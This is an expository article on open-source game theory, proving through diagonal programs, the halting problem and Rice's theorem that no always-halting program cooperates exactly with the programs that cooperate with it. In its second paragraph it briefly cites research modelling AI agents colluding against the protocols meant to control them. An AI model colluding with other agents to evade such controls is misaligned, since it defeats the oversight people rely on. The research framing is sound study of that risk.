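# Why no program can cooperate with exactly the programs that cooperate with it

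## Programs that read each other's code and the rule "cooperate exactly with cooperators"

In an open-source game, or program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses an action. The study of these games combines game theory with computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot compute. Much of the literature concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma and the hope that a program able to read its opponent's code could cooperate with programs that cooperate in return and protect itself from the rest. But among all possible opponents, no program that always finishes its computation cooperates with exactly those that cooperate with it.

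Tennenholtz developed the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) for software agents that act for their users on the Internet. Critch, Dennis and Russell, who gave open-source game theory its name, also apply the idea to human institutions in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), since one company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model AI agents colluding against the protocols meant to keep them in check.

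In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs here come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player on the left.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two more arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. A defector is also sure of at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0. Yet two defectors earn only 1 each, while two cooperators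 would earn 3 each.

In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in identical positions in the prisoner's dilemma will reason identically, so each can treat the choice as one between a payoff of 3 for both and a payoff of 1 for both. Howard calls this argument unusual and does not try to settle whether it holds for people. Howard instead replaces the people with two programs that receive each other's text as data, because one can then check what "similar" players will do.

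U(Y) is the action that program U takes when given the source code of program Y. In a match between X and Y, X plays X(Y) and Y plays Y(X). The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, so when they meet, CooperateBot scores 0 and DefectBot scores 4. Other programs base their action on the opponent's code. This changes the players' incentives, because a player who submits a different program may change what the opponent's program does, whereas in the ordinary game a player's choice of action cannot affect the opponent's. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

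### A program that recognises its own text

The oldest cooperative program in this literature cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Tennenholtz's version is a single conditional that checks whether the two programs are the same. It relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare with other files. In Tennenholtz's language, a program can refer to its own text by name, so the comparison is easy to write.

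Without that convenience there is a puzzle. The program needs its own text in order to compare the opponent's text with it, and it cannot simply store a full copy. As Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, points out, the whole program always has more symbols than any text written inside it. Howard's solution is to store half of the program and use that half twice. The algorithm, which Howard gives first in plain English, consists of a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The instructions run as follows:

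1. Check that the opponent's text begins with the passage in quotation marks.
2. Check that the remainder of the opponent's text is that same passage, enclosed in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, declare the two algorithms the same. Otherwise declare them different.

If the passage is called T, the only text that passes both checks is T followed by "T", which is the algorithm's own text. The algorithm doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself, so there is no regress. Howard also wrote it as a BASIC program of 37 lines: 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a line that marks the end. The program goes through its data twice, comparing them first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data.

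A quine is a program that outputs its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem is the general result behind quines. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program that runs the procedure on its own text and whatever input it receives. A definition such as "search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with me" therefore describes a real program, even though "me" refers to the program being defined.

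Howard named the exact-copy program MIRROR. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), and Oesterheld calls it Cooperate with Copies. Several people found it independently, apparently beginning with R. Preston McAfee in an unpublished 1984 paper. Two copies of MIRROR cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining MIRROR defects because the programs no longer match, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although it is not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

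MIRROR also does well in a crowd. Howard imagines a tournament with five MIRRORs and five DefectBots in which every program plays every other once. A DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine matches, 9 in all. A MIRROR earns 3 in four matches and 1 in five, which makes 17. (Howard's own table, where mutual cooperation is worth 2, gives 9 and 13.)

The weakness is that the BASIC program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If someone inserts extra spaces in one line and alters the stored data to match, the result is a second self-recogniser that does the same job, but the two defect against each other. If someone inserts the spaces and leaves the stored data alone, the altered program still cooperates with the original, because its data describe the original text. The altered text does not match the original's data, so the original defects. The altered program earns 0 and the original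 earns 4, although both compute the same function of their input. Nakayama proves in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* that every self-recogniser has such a self-sacrificing twin.

This can happen without anyone intending harm. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a programmer from another community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues compare a world full of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer can give CliqueBot a list of other program texts to accept, but then, as they note, the programmer has to do all the reasoning about which programs belong on the list. CliqueBot will still defect against any cooperator the programmer didn't think of.

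Nakayama expands the set of accepted programs more systematically. The program accepts any text that shares an ancestor with its own, where descendants may differ from the ancestor only by redundant instructions, drawn from a fixed finite set and added at the end. The check always finishes because a text of a given length can contain only finitely many additions. The program cannot be extended to accept exactly those programs that compute the same function as its own, because no program can decide for every pair of texts whether they compute the same function.

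### The rule, and opponents that never answer

The wish behind these designs does not mention texts at all. It concerns behaviour. A universal conditional cooperator would be a program U that halts on every input and satisfies, for every program Y,

U(Y) = C if and only if Y(U) = C.

"Every program" includes programs that loop forever when given U's source code, and for those Y(U) has no value unless we assign one. To avoid this, Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts. Howard limits time or program steps, and Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs that all halt on one another. Rubinstein allows all programs and assigns each player a default action for when there is no legitimate answer. Oesterheld also allows for a default action and suggests D.

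Here, a program that never answers counts as defecting, so U must defect against it after a finite time. Rubinstein admits that the choice of default is arbitrary, and it can matter. In one of his coordination games, a machine that always finds the best reply exists if the two players have the same default action, but not if their defaults differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is the cautious default, since an opponent stuck in a loop has not cooperated with U. U's designer could not avoid the issue by excluding such opponents. Nakayama shows that no program can decide, for every opponent, whether it always reaches a decision, so only an umpire that can do more than a computer could screen them.

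Two notions from computability theory make the difficulty more precise. A set is decidable if some program always halts and correctly determines whether any given item is a member. The set of prime numbers is decidable because a program can test a number by trying all smaller divisors. A set is semi-decidable if some program can confirm every member in finite time, though it may run forever on a non-member. An example is the set of programs that halt when given their own text as input. Running a program on its own text confirms that it belongs to this set if it halts. If it hasn't halted after a year, it may still halt later, and no other method decides every case. Nakayama uses the same two sets as examples.

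The set of programs that U cooperates with is decidable, because U always halts and its action gives the answer. The set of programs that cooperate with U is semi-decidable, because we can run an opponent on U's source code and wait for a C. The rule requires these two sets to be the same, but they never are. The proof uses an opponent that computes what U will do and then does the opposite.

### Three failures, one of which obeys the rule

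A program U can break the rule in two ways. It can defect against an opponent that cooperates with it, called a missed cooperator, or cooperate with an opponent that defects or never answers, called an accepted exploiter. A third kind of failure, the failed match, doesn't break the rule. It occurs when two conditional cooperators defect against each other, although a small change to one of them would have made both cooperate. The programs introduced so far include an example of each failure.

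| Match | Actions | Payoffs | Failure | Does the match satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR against CooperateBot | D, C | 4, 0 | MIRROR misses a cooperator | No |
| CooperateBot against DefectBot | C, D | 0, 4 | CooperateBot accepts an exploiter | No |
| MIRROR against a respaced MIRROR with matching data | D, D | 1, 1 | Failed match | Yes |

When U cooperates with an exploiter, U's owner loses a point, earning 0 instead of the 1 that defection would have earned. When U defects against a cooperator, U's owner earns 4 instead of 3 and the opponent bears the loss, so some authors do not regard this as a mistake. Barasz and colleagues argue that a good program should defect against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Their example is a person with a cold who wonders whether to go out and infect friends, as a favour to the virus for not having mutated into something worse. The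 rule instead treats unconditional cooperators like any other cooperators.

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Critch and colleagues also consider the property of never exploiting an opponent, which means never defecting against one that cooperates. They prove each property for a different program. Following the rule "cooperate exactly with cooperators" means having both properties against every opponent.

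Between two unexploitable programs, though, the rule holds automatically. Let A and B be unexploitable.

- If A(B) = C, then B(A) = C, because A never cooperates with a defector.
- If B(A) = C, then A(B) = C, because B never cooperates with a defector.

When two unexploitable programs play each other, they either both cooperate or both defect, and both outcomes satisfy "C if and only if C". This is why the failed match in the table satisfies the rule. MIRROR is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own exact text, and the respaced version is unexploitable for the same reason. DefectBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates. It therefore obeys the rule against any unexploitable opponent, and a population of DefectBots could obey it forever while each earned 1 per match. The rule excludes one-sided outcomes but does not favour 3, 3 over 1, 1, so a designer who wants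 cooperation needs something beyond the rule to produce it.

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, reach the same gap by treating each player's rule as a condition on the outcome. They call an outcome coherent if every action in it agrees with the condition its player has set. When both players use "I cooperate if and only if he cooperates", two outcomes are coherent, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and nothing in the conditions favours either. Some pairs of conditions leave no coherent outcome at all. Let the first player cooperate exactly if the second does, and let the second cooperate exactly if the first defects. If the first cooperates, then the second must be cooperating, which requires the first to be defecting. If the first defects, the second must cooperate, and then the first should have cooperated too. Barasz and colleagues object to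 this approach on the ground that a condition with several solutions, or with none, does not give a program anything definite to execute.

Rubinstein had made much the same complaint in 1998, in a comparison of three reasons that a player might give for choosing C:

1. "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C."
2. The player cooperates because the opponent would otherwise defect.
3. The player cooperates with opponents of the same kind and with no others.

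The first is the universal rule as a player would state it. Rubinstein concludes that it is not algorithmic and does not determine a unique action when the opponent uses the same rule. The second requires each player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend on what the player does. Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in the third, because a machine that recognises its own description can carry it out.

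## A program built to do the opposite of what is predicted

Let U be any program that always halts. Its designer may have used text comparison, simulation, proof search or a method nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who has U's source code can write an opponent that U gets wrong. This opponent, the diagonal program Y, computes what U will do when shown Y and then does the opposite. In the Python-like notation of Critch and colleagues, where Y.source stands for a copy of Y's own text, it looks like this:

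```
def Y(opp_source):
    if U(Y.source) == C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Y contains a full copy of U, so it can run U as a subroutine. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that Y can also use its own source code, Y.source. Y receives the opponent's code, as every program in the game does, but ignores it.

When U and Y play each other, there are two cases:

- If U(Y) = C, then Y(U) = D, and U has accepted an exploiter.
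- If U(Y) = D, then Y(U) = C, and U has missed a cooperator.

The rule requires U and Y to take the same action, but they never do. The argument relies only on U halting, so no always-halting program follows the rule against every opponent. Y repeats U's calculation rather than moving second or having access to U's actual move, and the calculation gives the same answer both times because it is deterministic.

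Y always halts because U does, and it plays the same action against every opponent because U(Y.source) has a single value that doesn't depend on the opponent's code. If that value is D, Y computes the same function as CooperateBot, and if it is C, Y computes the same function as DefectBot. U therefore fails on a program equivalent to one of these two unconditional programs.

### Which error a design makes

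A designer who rules out one of the two errors makes the other certain. Let U be an always-halting program.

1. If U is unexploitable, some unconditional cooperator exists that U defects against.
2. If U never defects against a cooperator, some unconditional defector exists that U cooperates with.

In both cases the program is Y. Suppose U is unexploitable. Then U(Y) cannot be C, because Y would defect and exploit U. So U(Y) = D, and Y cooperates with every program, including U. Now suppose instead that U never defects against a cooperator. Then U(Y) cannot be D, because Y would cooperate and U would be defecting against a cooperator. So U(Y) = C, and Y defects against every program, including U.

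This explains why Critch and colleagues needed two programs for their two properties. DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates, so it is unexploitable. CupodBot(k) defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects, so it never defects against a cooperator. Both facts follow directly from the assumption that the proof system proves only true statements. No program that always halts could have both properties against all opponents.

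Some designs can be ruled out without the diagonal program Y. MIRROR, which cooperates only with its own exact text, does not cooperate with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot cooperates with every program. Y is needed for designs that handle simple opponents like CooperateBot correctly.

### A simulator with a time limit

A program U runs the opponent on U's source code for at most one million steps. If the opponent returns C within that time, U returns C. Otherwise, U returns D. U cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and any opponent that loops forever. It is unexploitable because it cooperates only after a run in which the opponent returned C.

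To choose its action, this program's Y runs U on Y's text. U then simulates Y, and the simulated Y also starts by running U on Y's text. The simulated Y cannot finish within the million steps. Suppose it did, after t steps. Those t steps would include a complete run of U, which would itself simulate Y from start to finish and so take at least t steps. Y's remaining steps would bring the total above t, which is a contradiction. So the simulation runs out of time, U returns D, and Y returns C.

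If U needs ten steps to simulate one, Y answers after a little more than ten million steps. U's designer could raise the limit to twenty million, and the improved program would cooperate with the old Y. But the improved program has its own diagonal program, which answers after about two hundred million steps, so the improved program reaches its limit first and fails to cooperate with it.

U makes the opposite error if one line is changed so that it cooperates when time runs out and defects only if the simulated opponent returns D. This version never defects against a cooperator, because a simulated cooperator either returns C or runs out of time. The simulation of its diagonal program runs out of time for the same reason as before, so U cooperates, but the diagonal program defects against everyone.

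The same thing happens to CupodBot. Critch and colleagues point out that CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. A billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, should be plenty, so CupodBot(10^9) defects against DefectBot. But CupodBot(10^9) cooperates with its own diagonal program, which also defects unconditionally, so every proof that the diagonal program defects must be longer than a billion characters. Such proofs exist, since one can write out the program's computation step by step.

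### How much bigger the opponent has to be

Y need not be much more complicated than U, so U is not safe even against opponents of about its own size. The simplest way to write Y follows Howard's self-recogniser and includes U twice, once as instructions and once as data, which makes Y about twice as long as U. In a language such as Python, which can execute a stored text as a program, one copy is enough, because Y can use the stored text both to rebuild its own source code and to run U. Y is then longer than U by a roughly fixed number of symbols, however long U is.

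Y takes as long as U takes on Y's text, plus the time to write out that text and reverse the answer. A tournament with the same length and time limits for all entrants would therefore admit both U and Y, unless U was already close to the limits. This argument does not cover opponents too weak to run U.

Excluding programs that might loop forever does not help either. Every program halts in a language whose only loops run for a number of rounds fixed before the loop starts. Programs in such a language can still reconstruct their own text, call a subroutine and reverse its answer, so if U belongs to the language, Y does too. The failure therefore does not come from the difficulty of telling whether an opponent will ever answer.

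U itself, however, must halt for the result to hold. Rubinstein describes a machine that runs its opponent on the machine's own text and gives whatever answer the opponent gives. If the opponent never answers, neither does the machine. If an umpire records D for any player that never answers, this machine cooperates with exactly the opponents that cooperate with it. When it meets its own diagonal program, each keeps running the other, neither answers, and the umpire records mutual defection. But no computer could act as this umpire, just as none could screen entrants for endless loops.

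### The contrarian that reads its opponent

Y works against one particular U, and its author needs a copy of U in advance. A more ambitious program, the contrarian, takes its target from the input:

```
def Contrarian(opp_source):
    run the opponent on Contrarian.source
    return the opposite of its answer
```

Every always-halting U fails the rule against this single program, because the program plays the opposite of U(Contrarian) whichever U it meets. The contrarian is open to an objection, though it may look like a better proof than Y. U requires the actions to match and the contrarian requires them to differ, so the pair has no coherent outcome in the sense of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. A defender of U could say that the contrarian's requirement is impossible to meet, so failing to meet it is not a flaw in U.

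The contrarian also does not always halt. When it plays itself, it runs itself on its own text, which starts another such run, and so on forever. It could not return an answer in any case, since the answer would have to be the opposite of itself. Duclaux and colleagues consider only sets of programs that all halt on one another and on themselves, so the contrarian cannot belong to any such set.

The objection does not apply to Y, because Y imposes no condition on the outcome and halts with the same action against every opponent. There is therefore always a correct way for U to treat it. If Y always cooperates, the rule requires C, but U plays D. If Y always defects, the rule requires D, but U plays C. Every set that Duclaux and colleagues allow contains one plain program for each constant action. Y computes the same function as one of these programs, but a set that contains the plain version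 need not contain Y.

### Earlier results on prediction and best replies

The proof about U and Y is a short derivation from two standard tools, Kleene's recursion theorem and the diagonal method that Turing used for the halting problem. The closest published results concern prediction and best replies. Rubinstein gives several of them informally for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

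Rubinstein's Result 4 is that no machine can predict, for every machine, whether that machine will halt when given the predictor as input. If such a predictor existed, one could build a machine that obtains the prediction about itself and does the reverse, halting if the prediction is "does not halt" and looping forever if it is "halts". (The printed sketch has this machine compute the prediction about its input instead, but the contradiction needs the prediction about the machine itself.) Result 5 describes a general contrarian, a machine that goes through a list of all machines until it recognises itself, then runs its opponent with the contrarian's description as input and returns a different output. The contrarian halts whenever the opponent halts on that input.

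Rubinstein then applies Result 5 to a game in which one player has three actions and the other has two. Only player 1's payoffs matter for the argument.

| Player 1's action | Player 1's payoff if player 2 plays a | Player 1's payoff if player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 |

A machine that never gives a legitimate answer plays b by default, whichever player it represents. Player 1's best reply to a is a, which earns 3, and the best reply to b is c, which earns 2, while b is never a best reply. A machine that always makes player 1's best reply must therefore halt against every opponent, returning a if the opponent plays a and c if the opponent returns b or never answers.

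No such machine exists. Player 2 can use a machine that runs player 1's machine on the description of player 2's machine, returns b if the answer is a, and returns a if the answer is c. Player 1 then earns 1 when 2 was possible, or 0 when 3 was possible.

This result is almost the theorem about conditional cooperators. If we write C for action a, and D for player 1's c and player 2's b, the machine that Rubinstein rules out is by definition a universal conditional cooperator, which halts against every opponent, cooperates if the opponent cooperates, and defects if the opponent defects or never returns an action. The payoffs differ from those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the proof does not depend on them once we know which action the machine should return.

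Rubinstein credits many of these ideas to Ken Binmore (1987) and Luca Anderlini (1990). Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if every opponent is a machine that optimises in the economic sense. In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) concluded that rational play is possible on many restricted domains of games and opponents, but that each domain needs its own algorithm.

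Rubinstein doubts that the absence of an always-rational machine says much about bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on machines' time, size and ability to compute and observe. Those limits matter for any real program, but loosening them does not remove the problem, because each improved version of the timed simulator has a new diagonal program.

### Why DefectBot escapes the proof

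The Prisoner's Dilemma does have a machine that always makes the best reply to its opponent's action, namely DefectBot. Defecting gives a higher payoff against cooperators and defectors alike, so DefectBot doesn't have to predict what its opponent will do. Rubinstein notes that the same holds in any game where one action is best whatever the opponent does.

The conditional cooperator is impossible because its correct action changes with the opponent's. If U's action depends only on what the opponent does to U, there are four possible policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's action, and reverse it. CooperateBot and DefectBot carry out the two constant policies without any prediction. Any always-halting program meant to copy fails against the diagonal program Y. Swapping the two return lines in Y gives a program that does exactly what U does, so any always-halting program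 meant to reverse fails against it.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same players meet many times, so an opponent's later moves can depend on earlier ones, and defecting in every round may not be the best reply. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* starts with finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite memory. Every strategy that an automaton can carry out has a best reply that an automaton can also carry out, but there may be no automaton that can work out which reply that is. A Turing machine can always find it. The paper then allows Turing machines as players and concludes that the problem remains for a large class of games that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

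Even in the one-shot game, DefectBot is optimal only in the sense that defecting is the best reply to any action. A player who submits DefectBot against MIRROR earns 1, but would have earned 3 by submitting a copy of MIRROR.

Barasz and colleagues show that no program X does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. They consider an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X can earn at most 1 against it, while DefectBot earns 4. If X is DefectBot, a copy of DefectBot with different spacing earns 4 instead. The opponent only has to compare program texts, so the result does not depend on the limits of computation. The opponent also doesn't force X to break the rule, because X can match its defection by defecting.

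### Whether defecting against an unconditional cooperator is a mistake

When U is unexploitable, Y is an unconditional cooperator and U defects against it. Authors who see no mistake in exploiting such opponents would not consider this a flaw in U.

Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, argued that rational players should be able to exploit bad play. He warned that rational players who can cope only with opponents who reason as they do would be like an "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but insists that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, similarly objects that the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates "wastes" cooperation on agents who always cooperate. Altair therefore does not accept this program as a true version of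 timeless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

Barasz and colleagues note that the person with a cold owes the virus no favours for not mutating. More broadly, they argue that it is not obvious which things in the world are agents. Entities from viruses to governments show signs of pursuing goals, and with a sufficiently broad "what if", almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. People do not feel obliged to repay them all. But Barasz and colleagues add that negotiating with a virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. And if someone cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the situation would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

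Unlike an ordinary virus, Y does base its action on a prediction, but U's owner has nothing to gain from making U cooperate with it. If U's designer changed U so that it cooperated with its diagonal program, the diagonal program built from the new U would defect, and U's owner would earn 0 instead of 4. The objection therefore succeeds as far as the owner's payoff is concerned, since an unexploitable program loses nothing by failing to cooperate with Y. But Y's owner earns 0 instead of 3, and the two players together earn 4 instead of 6, so someone who wanted the rule for the sake of fairness or the total would still count this as a failure.

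The objection does not help designs that never defect against a cooperator, because the diagonal programs for these designs defect unconditionally, and U's owner loses a point by cooperating with one.

It does suggest a weaker rule, though: cooperate with exactly those opponents that cooperate with U and are not unconditional cooperators. An unexploitable U follows this rule when it defects against Y. Barasz and colleagues have a similar aim in PrudentBot, which cooperates only after also proving that its opponent defects against DefectBot. But no always-halting program can follow the weaker rule against every opponent either. We only need to add two lines to the diagonal program:

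```
def Z(opp_source):
    if opp_source == DefectBot.source:
        return D
    if U(Z.source) == C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

If U cooperates with Z, then Z defects and U has accepted an exploiter. If U defects against Z, then Z cooperates with U. In that case Z is not an unconditional cooperator, since it defects against DefectBot, so the weaker rule told U to cooperate. (If U happens to be DefectBot, the first test can name some other program.)

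If U should defect against Z because doing so also earns 4, as a defender of exploitation might argue, then U should defect against every cooperator, conditional or not. A designer who fully accepts this argument no longer counts it as an error when U fails to cooperate with a cooperator, and requires only that U be unexploitable, which DefectBot already is.

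## An opponent that cooperates only if another computation ends

Writing a diagonal program requires a copy of U. Other opponents defeat U without containing any part of it, because they cooperate only if some unrelated computation finishes. No program can always tell whether a computation will finish, a well-known result in computability theory.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a program p ever stops when run on an input x. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no program solves it. Suppose a program Halts(p, x) always returned the correct answer. Then we could write:

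```
def q(p):
    if Halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When q runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts(q, q) is true and stops if Halts(q, q) is false. Halts gives the wrong answer either way, so no such program exists.

Most textbooks credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper and that Turing designed its machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing proved that other problems are undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a certain symbol, and that problem converts easily into the halting problem. Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Strachey (1965) gave a version in a short letter headed "An impossible program". Turing had explained a proof to Strachey in a railway carriage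 in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details and uneasily felt that it must be long or complicated.

### How U would solve the halting problem

Let M be any program and w any input. The waiting program for M and w, or W for short, is:

```
def W(opp_source):
    run M on w
    return C
```

W ignores its opponent's code. If M stops on w, W cooperates with every opponent. If M runs forever, W never outputs a move, which counts as defecting.

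Suppose that U is a universal conditional cooperator. Then we could find out whether M stops on w as follows:

1. Write out the source code of W. This only means copying M and w into a template, so we don't have to run M.
2. Run U on that source code. U always halts, so it returns C or D.
3. If U returns C, conclude that M stops on w. If U returns D, conclude that M runs forever.

The conclusion would always be correct. If M stops, then W(U) = C, so the rule requires U(W) = C. If M runs forever, W(U) never returns a value, so the rule requires U(W) = D. These three steps would therefore solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so U does not exist.

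Suppose M searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could prove that this search would never end. A universal conditional cooperator's choice of action against W would have settled the question in finite time, and the same method would have worked for every other search.

The argument also gives, for any U that always halts, a specific opponent that U gets wrong. We replace the test in q with U's action against the waiting program for p and p, so that q loops if U cooperates and stops if U defects. Now suppose U plays the waiting program for q and q. If U cooperates, q runs forever on its own text, so the waiting program never outputs an action and U has cooperated with a program that doesn't cooperate back. If U defects, q stops, so the waiting program cooperates and U has defected against a program that cooperates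 with it.

The argument works whether a program that never returns an action counts as defecting, as it does here, or as cooperating. If it counted as cooperating, we could change W's last line to "return D". W would then defect if M stops and count as cooperating if M runs forever, so U's action would still reveal whether M stops.

*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same kind of reduction for a question about collusion in the repeated game. For each M, it constructs two other machines for which the answer is yes exactly if M halts, so no program can answer the question in every case.

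### Rice's theorem

W shows that one particular question about programs is undecidable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result. Rice's version concerns the sets of numbers that programs can list, while textbooks usually state the theorem for programs' inputs and outputs. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* uses these definitions:

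- Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and give the same output whenever they halt.
- A set of programs respects equivalence if, for any two equivalent programs, it contains both or neither.
- A set of programs is nontrivial if it contains at least one program but not all of them.

Rice's theorem says that no nontrivial set of programs that respects equivalence is decidable.

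Let K be the set of programs that return C when given U's source code. K respects equivalence, because two equivalent programs do the same thing on every input, including U's source code. K is nontrivial, because it contains CooperateBot but not DefectBot. So K is undecidable. The argument doesn't depend on what U does, so it also shows that no program can decide which programs cooperate with DefectBot, or with any other fixed text.

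The general proof, as in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), constructs a program that runs an arbitrary computation, M on w, and, if that run ends, does whatever a second program, whose behaviour we know, does. When the second program is CooperateBot, the constructed program is W.

K is still semi-decidable, but the programs outside K, which defect against U or never answer it, do not form a semi-decidable set. If some procedure could confirm each of them in finite time, we could run it alongside the opponent. One of the two runs would eventually show whether the opponent is in K, so K would be decidable, which it is not. So no procedure can confirm every case in which U ought to defect.

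The set of programs that U cooperates with is decidable, so it differs from K, which is undecidable. U therefore breaks the rule of cooperating with exactly the programs that cooperate with it.

Since A is decidable, Rice's theorem also implies that A is either trivial or fails to respect equivalence. Any always-halting program that cooperates with some opponents and defects against others must therefore treat two equivalent programs differently. MIRROR does this when an opponent's code has extra spaces. The simulator with a limit of a million steps cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against a program that counts to two million before returning C, although both programs compute the same function. A universal conditional cooperator could not do this, because equivalent opponents would take the same action against it.

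Barasz and colleagues prove that their proof-based programs treat equivalent opponents alike. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the programs search for proofs of any length, so they need not halt. Also, two opponents count as equivalent only if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that they always act alike.

### Why the errors never run out

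U is wrong about infinitely many opponents. If A and K differed only on the programs Y1, ..., Yn, we could write a program V that compares its input with these n texts. V would return the correct action from a stored list if it found a match, and U's action otherwise. It would always halt and would correctly decide membership in K for every program, which is impossible.

We may not know which actions belong on V's list, but some list of n actions is correct, and a program containing that list exists. Valmari (2013) makes the same point about programs that test for halting in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, showing that every such tester fails on infinitely many cases, though no single case makes every tester fail. The same is true of waiting programs. The one that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never answers, so any program that defects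 against it treats it correctly.

Even if a designer could write V, it would not be an improved version of U. V determines whether an opponent cooperates with U, but an opponent playing against V reads V's source code, not U's, and may act differently.

Some of Valmari's testers may answer "I don't know". One of them simulates the program for an enormous but limited number of steps. It answers "yes" if the program stops, "no" if the program returns exactly to an earlier configuration, since it must then repeat itself forever, and "I don't know" otherwise. A tester that answers "no" instead of "I don't know" is wrong only about programs that halt, and one that answers "yes" instead is wrong only about programs that don't. U has to make this choice between "no" and "yes" in every match, because the game allows only C and D.

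An unexploitable U never accepts an exploiter, so each of its infinitely many errors is a failure to cooperate with a program that cooperates with it. Infinitely many of these errors involve waiting programs, because if there were only finitely many, correcting them would give a solution to the halting problem. An unexploitable U therefore defects against infinitely many programs that cooperate with everyone. If its designer is happy to exploit unconditional cooperators, we can start each waiting program with a line that returns D against DefectBot. Unless U is DefectBot itself, it then fails to cooperate with infinitely many programs that cooperate with it but not with everyone. A program that never defects against a cooperator instead cooperates with infinitely many opponents that never answer.

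These errors differ from the failures that Barasz and colleagues describe for what they call slow-moving opponents. They construct an endless series of proof-based programs, WaitFairBot 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a program of the type they study defects against DefectBot, then from some number onwards it reaches mutual cooperation with none of the WaitFairBots. Each WaitFairBot cooperates only after a proof that implies its opponent's cooperation, so both programs defect in these failed matches, which obeys the rule.

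Infinitely many errors can still be rare. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, in one standard model, a program can solve the halting problem for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. This works because the tape in this model has a left edge, and the head of almost every large machine runs off it.

Valmari shows that such results depend heavily on the programming language. In an invented language, SpaciousC++, a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost all long programs are therefore trivial, and the share on which a simple tester fails approaches zero as programs get longer. If these trivial programs returned D, even DefectBot would treat almost every opponent correctly. But in languages that allow raw data at the end of a program's text, there is a fixed positive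 bound, the same for all testers with an "I don't know" option, and each tester fails on at least that share of programs once they are long enough. So a claim that U is "nearly always right" means little unless we know how the opponents are chosen.

### What a program can still learn from source code

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not prevent anyone from judging a particular one. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." A forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, takes the theorem to mean that an agent could not reliably determine another agent's decision theory from its source code. The replies point out that a program consisting only of "return 0" obviously halts. One also objects that, by the post's reasoning, nobody could establish any property of any program.

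The theorem also does not apply to properties of the text itself, such as its length or whether it contains a particular word. MIRROR can therefore always recognise its own text. Equivalent programs may have different texts, so the set containing only MIRROR's text does not respect equivalence.

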